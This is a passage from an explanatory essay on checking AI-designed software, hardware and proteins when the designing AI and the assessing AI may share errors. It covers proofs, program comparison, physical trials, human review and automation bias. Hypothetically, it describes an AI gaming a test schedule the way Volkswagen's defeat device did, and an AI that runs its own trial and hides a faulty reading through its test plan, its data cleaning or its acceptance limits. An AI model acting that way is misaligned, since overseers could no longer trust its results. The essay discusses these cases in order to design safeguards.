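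Here H is the compiled harness together with the library code it uses, and Run is a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A normal exit means no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion occurred. The proof covers all inputs below the size limit, rather than only those the fuzzer chooses, but uses the same harness and oracle.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Both this article and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) give the total as 180 million lines.

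While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library. Claude also found some logic errors. This is good evidence that attempting a proof can reveal bugs that fuzzing misses, even in libraries that already had working harnesses.

The theorems still leave out whatever the harnesses leave out. Such a theorem about the image harness above could be true even if the decoder crashed on seven-byte files, the save function corrupted memory and every picture came out upside down. Fuzzing has the same gaps, but people may be more likely to overlook them in a library labelled "formally verified". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop using that label for whole programs and instead speak of "formally verifying X properties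 of Y".

Claude did not choose what to prove, because the harnesses already existed. This is an important protection against shared error that a newly designed program would lack. If an AI wrote the decoder, the harness and the proof, all three would contain its assumption about the eight-byte header, and Rocq would correctly accept the result. The harness is therefore the part that most needs an independent author or a careful human reader. Unlike the proof, it is usually short enough to read in full.

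A compiler bug can't invalidate a proof about compiled code, and Keles adds that one model of the machine can serve programs in many languages. But the trusted base includes the models of the processor and of Linux, and Keles considers it "still huge". The theorems also cover only the library compiled for RISC-V, while much of the world's software runs on x86 chips. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026) presented a proof that covers a complete x86 program running as a Linux process, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The restriction to RISC-V may therefore be temporary, but finding out whether a chip behaves like its model requires trials on real hardware.

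OpenNET reports that in one case the researchers went beyond crashes and used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard, RFC 1950. Such a theorem can rule out wrong output as well as crashes. But it needs a formal version of the standard, and a mistake in that version could make the theorem wrong in the ways described for AI-written specifications.

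### Comparing separately written programs

Testers can sometimes find bugs without knowing the right output, by checking that two outputs are equal. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a fuzzer that generates a random program, passes it through part of a compiler and checks that the program still does the same thing afterwards. The fuzzer had found five bugs in one part of the LLVM compiler. However, if the original and transformed programs both go through the same later stages of the compiler before they run, the check may miss a fault in those stages that changes both in the same way.

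Valentin and colleagues apply the idea to AI-written code. They have a model write several programs for the same task in separate attempts, then run the programs on the same inputs. If each input has only one right answer and two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. They call the probability of a disagreement the model's incoherence on that task.

Let E be the probability that one of the model's programs is wrong on a randomly chosen input, and I the probability that two of them disagree. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, and each of these has probability E. Therefore

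I ≤ 2E

If two programs written by a model disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's error rate must be at least 5%. Researchers can measure this disagreement, and so get a lower limit on the error rate, without knowing any of the correct answers.

They tested this with 16 models on two sets of simple programming tasks, usually with ten programs per task. On tasks where a model made errors, its programs disagreed in 69% of cases on one set and 66% on the other, and there were no false alarms. Increasing the number of programs from ten to 50 raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points, which suggests that the models made many of the remaining errors nearly every time.

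The inequality gives no upper limit on the error rate. Someone who makes 299 comparisons, each with two new programs and a new input, and finds no disagreement can be 95% confident that the incoherence is below about 1%, but the programs could all be wrong. A model that always writes the bill-splitting function that rounds down has zero incoherence, but when three people share a bill, the function loses a cent or two on two-thirds of possible totals. Many pairs of agent-written programs in the launch-interceptor experiment did fail on exactly the same inputs.

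The comparison also avoids false alarms only if each input has a single right answer. When splitting a bill, it may not matter who pays the extra cent, so one correct program could return [34, 33, 33] and another [33, 33, 34]. The comparison would then report an error where there is none. A disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong, and the most common answer may be wrong.

### Restating the problem

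In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) change the problem to try to prevent programs from sharing a mistake. In their main example, a program receives a pattern and a target word. It must replace each question mark in the pattern with a letter so that the target's letters appear in order in the result, possibly with other letters between them. For the pattern "a?a" and the target "ab", the answer is "aba".

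GPT-4o wrote a correct program for this task in only 7% of attempts. In 23% of attempts it made the same mistake of failing to move on to the next letter of the target, so choosing the most common behaviour would select a wrong program. The model's own specifications didn't help either, because the one it wrote most often was so weak that it accepted both the correct program and the faulty one.

The researchers' tool instead has the model write programs for two related problems:

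- The first lists every valid answer for a given pattern and target.
- The second works backwards. It receives a pattern and a completed answer, and lists every target that would allow that answer. For the pattern "??" and the answer "ab", the targets are "a", "b" and "ab".

The tool then compares the two programs. Each answer the first one lists must lead back to the original target in the second, and the reverse must also hold. If the programs agree, the tool uses the first one's list to check solutions to the original task. In this example, it rejected the common mistake and selected the rare correct program. Because it compares complete lists, it can also handle tasks with several right answers.

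The method relies on the backward problem needing a different algorithm. A mistake such as failing to move on to the next letter has no obvious equivalent in that algorithm, so the model is unlikely to make a matching one. Dai and colleagues tested the tool on programming-contest problems with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that the tool raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 24% compared with other methods, including AI-written tests and specifications. All three models are now old, and stronger ones may make fewer mistakes of this kind but share more of those that remain.

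Dai and colleagues also proved that a suitable restatement does better than choosing the most common answer, but the proof depends on assumptions about how models make mistakes. They have to judge by intuition, and then test, whether a particular restatement makes the mistakes less correlated.

The method requires every solution to the original problem, right or wrong, to have exactly one counterpart in the restated problem, so a wrong program passes if the model also writes its wrong counterpart. A coding mistake will rarely produce such a pair, but a misreading of the task can, especially because the same model restates the problem.

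Suppose a British company asks for a program that prints dates as numbers, and the model assumes that the month comes first. The program prints 3 April 2026 as 04/03/2026. The backward program, which reads dates, makes the same assumption and turns 04/03/2026 back into 3 April 2026, so the two programs agree on every date. One example from the company, showing 3 April 2026 as 03/04/2026, would expose the mistake.

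## Physical testing

The company's example date exposes the error because it comes from outside the model that wrote both programs. Physical trial results also come from outside, so they can reveal the error even if the designer and the assessor both relied on a faulty simulation.

Suppose an AI designs a cooling system for an electric van's battery, with a metal plate under the cells. Its simulation assumes that the plate touches every cell, and predicts that the hottest cell will reach 48 °C during fast charging. An AI assessor runs the same simulation, gets the same figure and approves the design. In the real battery, a thin gap separates some cells from the plate, and one of them reaches 63 °C. A temperature sensor on that cell will show this even if nobody suspected a gap.

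### Real and simulated parts

Most trials replace some of the real world with a substitute, and a shared error can survive in the substitute.

| Trial | Real | Simulated or artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Bench test | The part and its physical response | Its surroundings and load |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The control computer, its program and its timing | The machine it controls, and the sensor signals |
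| Field trial | The whole system and its surroundings | Usually nothing, but somebody chooses the place, season and users |
| Laboratory assay | The sample and its reaction | The setting, and often a purified substitute for the natural target |

In a bench test, engineers charge the van's battery in a laboratory and record the temperature of its cells. The test can reveal the gap, but it can't show what a year of vibration does to the plate.

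In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the van's control computer runs its final program while a second computer simulates the battery and sends sensor readings. Engineers can safely rehearse a failed pump or a burning cell and catch a program that reacts too late. But if the simulated battery comes from the design model, it also assumes that the plate touches every cell, so the cooling system passes even if the real plate doesn't.

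A field trial of an electric van tests the finished vehicle on the road. It can expose mistakes in any part of the design, including some that nobody thought to simulate, but a trial in a mild spring gives little evidence of how the van will charge in a heatwave. Assays are the usual physical test for drugs and other molecules. They measure one reaction under controlled conditions, which may be several steps removed from the molecule's intended use.

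### What failure-free trials can show

A trial is good at exposing a shared error that causes frequent failures, but rare failures are much harder to rule out. For example, if the error makes half of all fast charges overheat, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five test charges will overheat.

Let p be the probability that a trial fails, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

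(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per trial is about 1%. A single failure in those trials would raise it to about 1.6%. For a system that runs continuously, the same calculation gives a bound of 3/t failures per hour after t hours without a failure.

| Failure rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 100 units |
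|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

The last row is a real requirement. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite it as the most frequently quoted figure for catastrophic failures in civil airliners. They do not consider it excessive because, even if it is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

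*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the average time testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The wait is about 1.14 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. The paper adds that testers can rarely run more than ten units because such systems are so expensive.

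Faster testing helps only some systems. If a program receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait falls to 16 days. But a flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so testers have little idle time to skip. Testers also need a way to decide whether each output is right, and checking an output may take longer than producing it.

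Finding and repairing faults during the trial brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system in which the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130, a less than fourfold improvement for nearly twelve times as much testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a long record without failures is weaker evidence about the repaired version. This matters for AI-designed systems because an AI can revise a design in minutes, much faster than anyone can repeat a long trial.

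Earlier evidence can reduce the testing needed. In a simple Bayesian model, suppose that what engineers already know is worth b failure-free hours. After t more hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(b + t) per hour. To show a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours with a 10,000-hour trial, b would have to be 2,999,990,000, so the claim would rest almost entirely on the earlier evidence.

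Few sources could supply that much. The fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example would fly roughly 100 million hours in 30 years, so even a record with no failures would give a bound 30 times too high. A new AI design has no such record, and using an older design's record requires an argument that the two designs are similar. If that argument comes from the simulation that produced the new design, the simulation's errors are also in b. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence raises the reliability that people can validate, but not enough to reach these targets.

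Knowledge of physics can justify a wider conclusion from a few trials. A beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold five, so one test at a high load covers many lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning does not apply to software, because software fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive stress. The van's cooling plate therefore needs far fewer trials than the program that controls its pump.

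According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Predicted and measured proteins

Biologists have built and measured many AI-designed proteins. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models designed binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. The models chose where on the target the binders should attach, ran specialised design software and ranked the candidates. The ranking relied mainly on three learned models that predict how a protein and its target fit together, so AI both designed and assessed the proteins.

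Two laboratories then made the proteins and tested them against 15 targets. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound. Of the designs Claude had ranked first for their target, 49% bound, so the predictions were useful. They were much less useful for identifying targets that no design would bind. When Shanehsazzadeh rescored all the designs under uniform settings, the median score was 0.72 for VEGF-A, a growth factor, and between 0.68 and 0.70 for MBP, a bacterial protein. In the laboratory, 54 of 90 designs bound VEGF-A and none of 90 bound MBP. The scores could also be too low. Many designs for latent GDF-8 scored near zero because the predictors could not model its structure, but 14 designs for it bound.

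The 3/n rule puts the success rate for MBP below about 3.3%, if the 90 designs count as independent trials. They are probably not fully independent, because they came from only three campaigns that used the same predictors. The result is still convincing evidence that these designs failed, because known binders attached to MBP in the same test, which showed that the target was working.

The assays also had errors. One laboratory fixed each design to a sensor and passed the target over it. The other made the designs in human cells, attached to part of an antibody. Their results agreed for 1,099 (89%) of the 1,235 designs both measured. Some apparent binding was a change in the liquid's optical properties, which also appeared when the laboratory tested an unrelated protein. A sixteenth target clumped together and stuck to the sensors, so Shanehsazzadeh excluded its 120 designs. The assays did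 not determine where on its target a protein had attached, so the predicted positions are unconfirmed.

A later campaign, described in Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), had a lower success rate. An internal research version of Claude generated 318,484 designs against five toxins and chose 180 for laboratory testing, and researchers working with Claude added 31. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) reports that 17 of the 211, or 8%, met the criteria for binding. No design bound the toxin Ts1, and none intended for several toxins met the criteria for more than one.

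The assays are good evidence that the 17 proteins bind, but nobody has tested whether any of them can stop the toxin from doing harm, which is the purpose of an antivenom. A protein may attach to a part of the toxin that plays no role in poisoning. The assays also used toxins made in a laboratory, so binding to toxin from real venom is untested.

Biohub, a research organisation, tested both the binding and the function of its own AI-designed proteins. Between 36% and 88% of its small binders attached to their targets, depending on the target. In a laboratory test of function, the binders for PD-L1, a protein that cancer cells use to evade the immune system, also restored signalling in immune cells. This result is still far from showing that a patient would benefit.

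*Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) presents an AI method that uses detailed simulations of electromagnetic fields to design the copper layout of radio circuit boards. The paper warns that the method remains subject to simulation error and calls for manufacturing checks and physical validation before use. A second AI that checked the layouts with the same simulator would be subject to the same error.

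### How AI error gets back into a trial

If the AI that designed the van's cooling system also plans the trial, runs it and interprets the measurements, it can hide the hot cell in several ways.

An AI that plans the tests for its own design may choose the wrong operating conditions. If the design doesn't account for drivers charging a hot battery straight after a long motorway climb, the test plan probably won't either. The design may then pass a test that starts with the battery at 20 °C.

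Engineers can also use simulation to decide which trials to skip. If there are 1,000 possible combinations of weather, load and charging speed, they might test only the 50 that rank as most dangerous in simulation. If the simulation is wrong about ten of the other 950, the trials will miss all ten. Testing another 50 combinations drawn at random from the 950 gives a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten, and testing about 245 raises that chance to 95%. The protein campaigns skipped trials in the same way, and more than 318,000 of the scorpion designs never reached a laboratory. Skipping a dangerous condition can leave a fault in a product, which is more serious than missing a good binder.

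AI-written software may run the test rig and clean the data. A common cleaning rule discards readings that look impossible. Suppose a battery is predicted to reach 48 °C, and the software treats any reading more than ten degrees above that as a sensor fault. It would then delete a reading of 63 °C, and the report would show the battery behaving as designed.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a mistake Claude Opus 5 made while analysing raw files from an instrument that identifies the hydrogen atoms in a molecule. Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared after a chemical test, but its own check showed that only two had. It could correct this because it had the raw file. In the same project, it worked out an undocumented file format and confirmed its reading by reproducing the instrument's recorded totals for all 2,664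 scans. Those totals were a reference that did not depend on Claude's interpretation of the format.

The acceptance limit can also come from the design model. Suppose the cells' manufacturer sets a maximum of 60 °C, but the AI's model wrongly uses 65 °C. If the test plan takes its limit from the model, a cell correctly measured at 63 °C passes even though it exceeds the manufacturer's maximum.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

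A system can also pass because its designers know exactly what the test will be. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but not on the road. In the official test, a car stands on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, vehicle speed and how long the engine had been running. It switched the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced their effect in ordinary driving.

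Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by using portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on public roads. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. Both cars had met the limit when tested on rollers. A BMW in the same study generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, so road driving alone did not explain the excess. The US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen of cheating in September 2015, and the company admitted it.

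The laboratory's instruments correctly measured the cars' low emissions during the test. More repetitions of the same schedule would have produced more passes and lowered the 3/n rule's upper bound on the failure rate, but that rate applied only to the laboratory.

Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests on purpose, but an AI that tunes an engine controller against a published test schedule could produce a similar result without any intent to cheat, because settings that work badly outside the schedule would not reduce its score. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval process, which makes the test conditions harder to predict.

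### Protecting the trial

A test is least predictable when an outsider chooses the conditions after the design is final. For the van, a test laboratory could draw the air temperature, load, route and charging speed at random from agreed ranges. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use to predict reliability, so the draw should reflect how people use such vans. Testers should add trials for rare but dangerous conditions and report them separately so that they do not distort the reliability estimate.

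Testers should take the acceptance limit from a source other than the design model, such as the cell manufacturer's data sheet, and set it before the trial. Shanehsazzadeh wrote the rule for combining the two laboratories' results after both had reported, so the rule could have been chosen to give a higher success rate. The effect was small, with 354 binders under the combined rule and 336 under one laboratory's own classification. Readers can calculate this difference because the raw measurements are public.

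For the same reason, the instrument should save its raw data where the designing AI can't change it, before any software cleans it. The report should list every reading that the software discarded. Someone can then run a different program on the same data and find the missing 63 °C.

The people measuring a design should know as little as possible about what its designer expects. The protein designs reached the two laboratories in shuffled order, and Adaptyv, one of the two, confirms that it did not know which Claude model had designed which protein. Neither laboratory saw the other's results. They also used different methods, so a fault in one sensor was unlikely to affect both sets of results.

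Calibration also needs a reference from outside the design. If the AI adjusts the van's temperature sensors to match its simulation, they will agree with the simulation even if it is wrong. A technician can instead compare them with a certified thermometer. The team can then build one battery with a deliberate gap under a cell and put it through the whole trial. If that battery passes, the sensors, the software or the acceptance limit must be at fault.

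## Human review

People can compare a design with facts that appear in none of the documents the other methods rely on. A trial of the van's battery can show that every cell stays below 60 °C, but not whether the buyer needs a van that charges quickly in a heatwave. Someone who knows the buyer's business can notice that the test plan leaves this out.

Some of these facts concern what the customer wanted. The British company knows that 03/04/2026 means 3 April, even if nobody wrote it down. Others concern the setting. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Claude repeatedly accepted an interpolation method that breaks a bond-market convention that a bond trader would probably have recognised. The choice of reviewer matters, because a reviewer with no experience of bonds might have done no better than Claude.

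### Reading designs, specifications and reports

People miss many faults when they read a design. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted problems in small programs, ranging from logic bugs to duplicated code, and asked 29 developers to review them. Developers working without AI found a median of 50% of the problems. The students who read one of the railway-signalling programs did about as well.

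Reviewing a specification instead of the program often means reading much less, but people can misjudge even short statements. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with an AI-written postcondition, and asked whether the postcondition was correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

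One function returns the distinct numbers that two lists have in common, in order. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. The faulty postcondition keeps duplicates from the first list, so it compares [1] with [1, 1] and rejects the correct result. Of the programmers who saw this postcondition, 10% recognised the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

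A specialist with more time can do much better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers read 300 Lean specifications alongside their descriptions, without help from AI. Reading and proof attempts together exposed 14 specification errors, of which reading found 12. In nine of those cases, a runnable version of the specification had already been validly proved to agree with the formal one. Both versions contained the same mistake, so the proof could not reveal it. Proof attempts exposed the two errors the reader had missed. The count excludes any errors that both methods missed.

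Reviewers may also have to judge another assessor's report. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers changed some of its ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each one. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Even when they recognised a bad rating, they rarely revised their own.

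A correct verdict from a non-learned tool can also mislead, because it may cover less than it seems to. A reviewer who learns that Dafny accepted a program still has to check whether the program had any postconditions.

### Forty-five scientists

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., May 2026) compares human and AI peer reviewers of scientific papers in unusual detail. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI agents, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by the evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

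| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant.

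The scientists praised the AI reviewers for statistical rigour and for reading code, which one scientist admitted they rarely do because it takes so long. They most often complained that the AI reviewers didn't know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing all the settings needed to reproduce its analysis. A scientist replied that CERN, the physics laboratory, keeps these internally and does not expect authors to release them. The AI reviewers also said that some things were missing when they were in the paper. Claude complained that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the paper gave an equation for doing so.

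When Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% from two human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were limited to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. If two reviewers share two criticisms, 2 of 25 pairs match (8%) when each reviewer makes five, but only 2 of 81 (2.5%) when each makes nine.

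The three AI reviewers together raised 59% of the human criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported, so an all-AI panel would have missed about two-fifths of the best human points. But 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing a human had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. This is good evidence for using both human and AI reviewers. The models are no longer the newest, but on a later benchmark from the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 matched 39% of the best human criticisms, compared with 38% for Opus 4.5.

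The comments also show how a human check can turn into another AI check. One scientist wrote of three criticisms of the same paper, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code." For a fourth, the scientist asked Claude Opus 4.6 instead of reading the code. Claude Opus 4.5 had written one of the four criticisms, so one Claude model may have confirmed another's work in what was recorded as a human judgment. Four comments on one paper are too few to affect the study's results, but they were about code, where the AI reviewers were most useful and hardest for people to check.

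### Before and after an AI verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. Liu and Gao distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Errors of omission matter more for shared errors, because an AI assessor that makes the same mistake as the designer will not flag it.

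Errors of commission, in which a reviewer follows a system's wrong advice, can be very common. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

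The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives some evidence of omission in code review. For some programs, developers started from a review by ChatGPT, which on average contained 42% of the planted problems. They ended with a median of 50%, the same as when developers worked alone. If they had also found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, they would have reached about 71%. Perhaps those problems were harder for people as well, but the developers also seem to have searched less widely. They commented on 484 different lines of code in total when working alone, compared with 371 when they started from ChatGPT's reviews. The AI reviews saved no time. When developers started from a review that contained every planted problem, they usually reported them all.

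ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4, and current models find many more faults. Relying on them will therefore help more often, but if reviewers still check mainly what the AI flags, they are unlikely to find the faults it misses.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) compared human reviews of AI-generated video advertisements made with and without findings from AI judges. Two reviewers who could not see the findings marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. When reviewers could see them, a majority marked it as wrong in 58%. Some of the additional marks were probably real faults that the two reviewers had overlooked. However, reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, although only 46% were correct according to labels made without seeing the findings.

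The findings also led the reviewers to mark scenes at more similar rates. Without them, one of the two had marked far fewer scenes than the other. With the findings visible, that reviewer marked 59% of scenes, close to the other reviewers' 64%. Agreement among people who have read the same AI report is weak evidence that the report is right.

A randomized trial in medicine found no benefit from having doctors judge cases before seeing an AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors diagnostic cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first and then revised their answers scored 82%, up from 75% for their initial answers without AI. The three-point difference between the two groups was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next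 steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

This is a serious objection to making every reviewer judge first. But the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so doctors who deferred to it usually gained. The trial did not report how often they caught its mistakes, the figure that matters most for shared error. The second opinions were also not fully independent. Transcripts suggest that the AI drew on the doctors' answers, although it was told to analyse each case before considering them.

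No experiment here directly compares the two orders in reviews of AI-written code. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still called for controlled studies of automation bias in that setting.

### Summaries, excerpts and explanations

A reviewer who never sees an AI verdict may still rely on AI to prepare the material under review. In the hypothetical billing system, the specification, code and tests all omitted customers who change currency before a refund. If the same AI writes a summary for the reviewer, it will probably omit them too.

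Experienced people can also rely too heavily on summaries. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes an experienced developer who gave up a careful review after reading a confidently worded AI summary. This single account doesn't show how common the problem is. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI links a code change to the wrong issue in the project's list of tasks, and the change's author accepts the link without checking. Later AI stages summarise the change in the wrong context and select reviewers with the wrong expertise.

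Selecting excerpts gives an AI similar influence. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that a journal or conference generate a view of the evidence from the executed code, and that scientific reviewers read it before the authors' narrative. The authors could not rewrite this view to hide a limitation. But if an AI extracts the evidence, it may leave out something that the designing AI also considered unimportant. In the battery trial, both AIs might treat the reading of 63 °C as a sensor fault, and the reviewer would never see it.

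Explanations of formal statements can do harm too. Kaufman and Murali showed participants some of the postconditions with a plain-English comment and others without one. They had expected accurate comments to help, but found no significant improvement. Comments that left out part of the postcondition made participants less accurate than complete comments did, and raised their average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. The participants could at least compare the comment with the Python code, whereas someone who can't read Lean has only the explanation.

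Reviewers' training could also cause shared errors. A junior analyst who learned bond pricing from Claude might accept the same wrong interpolation as Claude, even when working alone. This is plausible, but the studies of reviewers described here did not measure it.

### Review capacity

Careful reading takes time, and AI has greatly increased the amount there is to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program. After ten months, the company had nearly reached its target and labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

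The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. But the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, nor did the rate of fixes after merging.

One interpretation is that review remained effective. The AI's code may have been good, and the automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. The steady rate of later fixes supports this, because developers often repair a faulty change without reverting it.

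The other interpretation is that reverts and fixes are a poor measure of missed faults, since someone has to notice a fault before undoing or repairing it. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% but developers notice and revert only a quarter of the faulty changes, the revert rate is still 2%. Faults caused by misreading a requirement are especially likely to go unnoticed, because the program runs normally and passes its tests.

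The results make a large rise in obvious faults unlikely, but they are weak evidence about shared errors. Even if the revert rate stays constant, doubling the number of changes will about double the number of reverts.

Other projects show signs of thinner review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The share of non-AI changes that received a human review held at about 80%, but reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both AI and non-AI changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that combined human and AI work in the open-source projects it studied received no review or comment from another person.

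### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians face the same shortage of readers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 articles with new results, many with Lean proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to treating the problems as solved on the day the articles were released. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but writes that "this is also basically an appeal to authority".

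The argument treats a mathematical proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a skeptic who doubts it until the reasoning compels belief. Lean mechanises the skeptic's part. In Friedman's view, though, mathematicians do not know that a result is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves, and a certificate from Lean is an unsatisfying substitute.

Unlike an expert's word, a Lean verdict can be rechecked by anyone with the proof file and enough computing power, using kernels written by different people. A reader who finds a flaw can overturn the verdict regardless of who published it. Mathematicians also use many published theorems they have never checked, and nobody could study 13 million lines closely enough to be convinced by them. Some trust is still necessary, because few people will rerun the proof and those who do rely on the trusted base.

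This reply gives better grounds for trusting the proof than for trusting the statement it proves. In *AuXSpec*, a person found nine specification errors only by reading specifications that already had valid proofs. For AI-designed software, it is sensible to have several kernels check the proof and have people study the theorem, its definitions and its axioms. Friedman's point about understanding still applies to engineers who will have to change the design later, since they can't learn from a certificate why the design works.

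### Keeping human judgement separate

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. Liu and Gao cite research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance, although the medical trial found no gain in accuracy. Recording both verdicts separately also lets the team see which faults each reviewer missed and estimate the covariance. The AI should likewise answer before seeing the human's verdict. Once both verdicts are recorded, the human reviewer can read the AI's findings and add to the original list.

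Reviewers can check a short specification better if they try examples. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers decided that a postcondition was wrong, they worked through an example that it failed. A reviewer could write down the right results for a few awkward inputs, such as a list with repeated numbers, before seeing the specification. Checking the specification against those results would expose the faulty postcondition that 90% of programmers missed.

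Seeded faults can measure whether a reviewer is still reading carefully. At the company that doubled its output, they could have helped to show whether reviewers were still as careful as before. The team should plant them before any AI summarises the material, so that the test includes faults the summary leaves out, and remove them before release. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 10 of 20 seeded faults, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Some of the seeded faults should be ones the AI assessor is known to miss, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by copying its findings.

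## Combining the methods and tracing what they share

Dependence between assessors can be less obvious than a reviewer copying an AI's findings. A proof assistant and a test rig work differently, but the specification for one and the test plan for the other may be based on the same mistaken document. A team that combines several assessors therefore needs to know where each one's inputs came from.

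### A provenance table

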